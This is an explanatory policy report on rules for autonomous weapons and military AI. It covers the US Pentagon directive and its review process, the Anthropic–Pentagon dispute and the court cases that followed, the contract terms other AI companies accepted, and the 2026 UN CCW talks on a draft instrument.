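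The rules also require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war.

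These rules could keep a badly tested weapon out of service, but they set no maximum error rate. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and they decide what is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) cited experts who pointed out that the directive still did not forbid developing or deploying autonomous weapons.

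There is no public sign that the Pentagon has revised the directive since July 2026, when Tan called for updated definitions. The latest published edition dates from January 2023. A revision might not become public immediately, because the law requires the Pentagon only to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

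- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may target only equipment, such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations, again by targeting equipment.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

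In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and obey the law of war. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. According to Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through one by 2019. The Pentagon must report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

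### One drone goes through the review

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that patrols a 20-by-20-kilometre square for two hours, looks for vehicles carrying air defence radars, and dives into any it finds without contacting anyone.

1. Staff decide whether the drone is autonomous. It is, because a commander will choose only an area and a type of vehicle, not particular vehicles.
2. Staff check the exemptions. None applies, because the drone goes looking for targets instead of defending something. If it only jammed the radars, it would need no senior review.
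3. The first three officials examine the design. They check how the drone keeps to its area and time limit, how it accounts for people near a target, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. They might ask what it would do about a radar vehicle parked beside a clinic.
4. Engineers build the drone, and testers try it against decoys and radars that switch off. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.
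5. The second group of officials examines the test results, the training and the controls. Lawyers must have completed a full review by then.
6. A commander orders a launch. Nobody has to approve the individual attacks.
7. If the Air Force later wants the drone to hunt command trucks or fly over a city, it probably needs both approvals again, because the directive requires this when targets or surroundings change substantially.

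If tests show that two of every 100 vehicles the drone attacks are not radars, 500 attacks would include about ten mistakes. The officials could lawfully accept that error rate over an empty desert and reject it near a town, and the directive sets no maximum error rate for either place.

The commander's choice also depends on what they know. With that morning's imagery and a day to plan, a commander can judge whether any civilian vehicle in the area might resemble a target. A commander who receives 40 search areas from planning software an hour before the attack cannot do this properly for each one. The directive requires training and "appropriate care", but it does not set a minimum time for the decision or require a recent picture of the area.

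The Air Force could also avoid the reviews by removing the hunting mode and having an operator select three particular radar vehicles before each launch. The drone would then be semi-autonomous, even if it used the same recognition software to find them.

### How far the rules reach decision-support software

Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends on where it runs. If a program built into a weapon finds possible targets, ranks them and shows them to the operator, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, but the directive's rules on testing and controls apply to it. If the same program runs at a headquarters and sends its list to an officer, the directive does not apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

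That exclusion is harder to justify for software such as Maven, which can now send a fire order directly to an artillery unit. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need. A lawyer could argue that software connected to the guns is related equipment, although the Pentagon has not treated Maven that way. Even if it did, Maven would count as semi-autonomous as long as an officer selected each target, so it would need better testing but no senior review.

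### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

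In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, though better technology could change that. The company restricted surveillance because it was concerned that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei told the Pentagon that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

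The Pentagon's chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, saw the restrictions as interference in operations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception. Needing permission in the middle of a battle would be a serious problem, but the Pentagon would need it only if it used Claude for one of the two prohibited purposes, and it could use other software for those.

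Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

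Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access requested.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He said the United States would never let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day, with Claude still part of Maven.

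Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, one in a federal court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

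In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military technology during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the order and wrote that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

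The courts then reached opposite conclusions:

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Anthropic won almost every claim | The Pentagon won by two judges to one |

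In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat. But Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on military systems, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also thought the Pentagon had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, since it had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the designation.

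The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement on national security. The decision is explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation does not require bad intentions, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor could count as a risk for enforcing terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

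Henderson's warning also matters for other suppliers. A supplier that objects to a military use can normally expect to lose the contract. If the ruling stands, it may also risk exclusion from other companies' government work, which would make it less likely to ask for limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to reconsider the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and no decision has been reported since. Until it acts, the exclusion under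 the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's win in California.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

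Amodei was a competitor who had just lost a customer, but OpenAI's clause does leave a large gap, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to control each attack. If the Pentagon used a language model to run the radar-hunting drone and the drone passed both reviews, Anthropic's terms would still prohibit it, while OpenAI's clause might not. OpenAI also said it would keep technical safeguards and involve its staff, which could matter more in practice than the clause.

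Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses before the deadline, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

None of these contracts would have prevented the kind of over-delegation reported in Gaza or at Minab. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help rank targets as long as it did not conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Officers could have approved the whole list without checking it and still complied with those terms.

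### Who should set the limit

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. If its engineers have seen the model confuse ambulances with troop carriers, the supplier should be able to refuse to sell it for choosing targets. But a contract gives a supplier little control over how a military fights. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means, and the Pentagon could turn to competitors with looser terms.

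A company's executives also have no democratic mandate to decide how a country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to depend on such a supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI company it likes, so she and Thayer disagree mainly about whether it could also punish the company it rejected.

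The executive branch has the most information about weapons and can tighten or loosen its rules quickly. A deputy secretary approved the current directive, and another could replace it without a vote in Congress. The department that writes the rules also wants the weapons, and it is under pressure to move quickly because Trump ordered the military in June 2026 to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

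The Pentagon's promise to use AI only lawfully is less reassuring than it sounds, because no American law requires a person to approve each attack. The law of war limits whom a weapon may attack and requires commanders to take care. Congress could require human approval, and its rule would bind every supplier and every future secretary. Congress is slower than the Pentagon and its suppliers and knows less about the technology, so it is better suited to setting a minimum than to writing detailed requirements for each weapon.

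### What a legal minimum could require

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would also restrict the use of AI in domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launches. So far Congress has mostly required reports and notices about autonomous weapons, which help it monitor the Pentagon but do not prevent the weapons from being used.

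One objection to a legal minimum is that some weapons, such as a ship's missile defences or a drone in jammed territory, cannot always wait for a person's approval. Congress could copy the directive's exemptions for missile defence. The jammed drone is a harder case, because a law that stopped it from hitting civilians by mistake would also stop it from hitting some real launchers. An enemy without such a law would not face this restriction.

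The meaning of "authorisation" is also unclear. If a commander's order to launch counts, the radar-hunting drone already complies, and the law would change little. If a person must approve each attack, the law would ban the drone even over an empty desert, where it might be safer for civilians than a hurried air strike.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The evidence from Gaza and Minab supports them. If a rule requires only that an officer approve each attack, the officer can comply after spending 20 seconds on a target, or with an old database entry as the only evidence.

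A more useful law would specify what has to happen before the approval. For targets chosen in advance, it could make the safeguards that were missing at Minab legal duties, by requiring a named officer to record a fresh check of each file and answer any warnings. At 12 minutes per file, 17 officers could check 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift, and 17 is a small number for a military planning the first day of a war. Moving targets would need a shorter check.

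Officers under pressure could fill in such a record as automatically as they click "accept". Congress would therefore need inspectors with access to classified files, who could pick a sample of strikes and compare each record with the images available that day.

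## The UN talks on autonomous weapons up to November 2026

A law passed by Congress would bind only American forces. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014. They agreed on a draft text in September 2026, but in November they failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty based on it. The draft would cover a drone that hunts for radars by itself, but probably not software such as Lavender or Maven, as long as an officer approves each target.

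### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's 128 parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Supporters of new rules often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before any army had used them. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the laser ban by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

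The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including a protocol that it would not have to join.

In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings over three years. By September 2025, 42 states considered his draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus a year later.

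### Which weapons the draft covers

The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose its timing and a specific target or group of targets. Based on the chair's explanation in a UN transcript, this distinction is nearly the same as the one in the US directive.

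The chair also said that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose. The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks this could make the text cover a great deal of other equipment (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, such as a launcher and its missile. The adopted wording covers components "operating together", which might include an analysis program that only sometimes sends targets to an autonomous weapon. Many states would then have to review that program's legality as they do for new weapons. The chair thought the adopted wording meant the same as the earlier wording.

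### What human control would require

Many governments and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. Even Britain, which resists a treaty, uses the phrase. In its defence policy, it promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal.

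Earlier versions of the Geneva draft used the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 more than 70 states wanted a binding standard of this kind to apply from a weapon's design to its use, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Under such a standard, designers might have to build a drone that behaves predictably and that its operators can switch off, and a commander might have to know enough about the drone and the search area to foresee what it is likely to attack.

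The phrase did not specify when the person has to exercise that judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether the person could do so before the system selected a target. If so, a commander who carefully chooses the area and launch time might meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

The adopted report requires human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war. It lists measures that states should take:

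- Operate the weapon under a responsible human chain of command.
- Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation.
- Make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.
- Guard against biased data and automation bias.

In the last days of the talks, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair says it still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. That requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability, but the final text gives engineers fewer criteria to test weapons against.

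The draft prohibits little that is not already unlawful, because it restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning those that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. By contrast, a school becomes a military target only if soldiers use it, and software may be unable to establish that from the air.

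### The draft applied to a drone and a target list

The draft covers the radar-hunting drone from the Air Force example, which also counts as autonomous under the US directive. The drone would probably comply with the draft because its commander has already limited the area, the duration and the type of target. Nobody can switch it off after launch because it flies without a radio link, but the draft requires an off switch only where one is feasible.

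Like the American rules, the draft sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for the commander to study the area. The ICRC's proposal would ban the drone if the Air Force reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers, but the draft would not.

The draft probably does not apply to a program that lists 1,000 suspected militants for an officer to approve one at a time, because a person chooses each target and the timing of each attack. This would be true even if the officer spent only twenty seconds on each name. The measures against automation bias would not apply either.

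If the army connected the program directly to armed drones and removed the officer, the program and drones together would probably count as an autonomous weapon. Putting the officer back to click "accept" 1,000 times might take them outside the rules again, even if the officer never rejected a name. On Sari's broad reading, the draft could still apply because the program and drones could attack without the clicks, but the negotiators left that question open.

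### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding text. 日本時事新聞 compares their plans with another proposal in the conference papers and with the final decision:

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
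|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | Text whose legal force is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the meeting, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they continued informally. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, Jurist reported.

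*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those terms. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

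The expert group, which previously had only to draft elements of the instrument, must now write the full instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this result a "significant step forward". But the recommendation requires consensus, so the governments that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block a protocol in 2028. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

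### Where the main governments stand

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In March, American delegates had rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care".

The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, where several other governments explained their positions. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not commit to a ban. Austria, one of the seven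 proposers, argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and wanted a protocol to separate "the acceptable and the unacceptable".

Two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) said that Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. France proposed a text with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both had been among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

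Ukraine's position is harder to establish from public statements. It was not one of the seven proposers, but it did not vote against an October UN resolution calling for negotiations. Its government says a human decides on each strike, so it could accept many limits without changing its declared policy. But it is testing drones that find their own targets, and a ban that Russia ignored could put Ukrainian troops at a disadvantage.

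### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon, so even without a new protocol, a commander may not launch a drone that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also doubt that one standard of control can fit both a ship's defence against incoming drones and a drone searching a city. The United States and Russia argue that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, in which case a broad ban might lead to more deaths.

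Supporters reply that the existing rules are too general. Suppose two armies launch identical drones over the same town. One army's lawyers require the commander to know only the drone's average error rate, while the other's require a picture of the streets taken that morning. Both armies can claim to have taken all feasible precautions, and no treaty specifies which is right. Austria wants a protocol partly to prevent countries from interpreting the rules so differently. A protocol would help only if it were more specific than the draft, which mostly leaves the choice to commanders.

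The American argument about speed is only partly convincing. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 to write its first non-binding version, two years after the seven states' deadline for a draft protocol. But a protocol would need time to take effect after its adoption, and the laser ban took almost three years. A binding text that is hard to amend could also become outdated, although a simple rule such as a ban on targeting people would stay relevant longer than technical requirements.

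### Autonomy is hard to inspect

An inspector can count missiles, but may learn very little about a drone's autonomy by looking at it from the outside. Two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer may follow different rules. One waits for a pilot to select a truck, while the other attacks whichever truck its software rates most highly. Conn (2025) describes autonomous functions as depending on code, sensors and algorithms inside the weapon, and on networks and user inputs outside it.

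Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly installed target-selection software on 500 of them. Inspectors who examined the code on 100 randomly chosen drones would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 500. But the army could install the software the day after the inspectors left. Governments may also not allow such inspections. In September Turkey said nothing in the report should require it to share source code or training data.

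Investigators can sometimes find evidence after an attack, as Ukrainians said they did in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would have made the software there much harder to read. Even a drone with an antenna can choose its own target. A treaty could require armies to record who selected each target and when, and to show investigators the records after a suspicious strike. An army could falsify the records, but it would have to make them match the radio traffic, the wreckage and its own soldiers' accounts.

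The ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections, so a treaty can exist without them. But armies have more to gain from drones that work despite jamming than they had from blinding lasers, so they would be more tempted to violate a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Going through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single country cannot block a resolution. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution is not binding and did not start a separate treaty process, which would require another Assembly vote.

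The General Assembly has done so for other weapons, with mixed results. After three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. China abstained in that vote too, but joined the treaty in 2020. In 2017, 122 states at a conference set up by the Assembly voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

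A treaty from the Assembly could go further than the CCW draft, for example by covering police use and restoring the rules on design. Russia says moving the talks elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and 日本時事新聞 objects that Japan would be bound while its neighbours' weapons stayed outside the rules. The same could happen under a CCW protocol, since Russia and China could decline to join it.

States that join a treaty may still leave it when they feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia moved to withdraw from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments had negotiated that ban outside the CCW after the CCW's parties could agree only on weaker limits.
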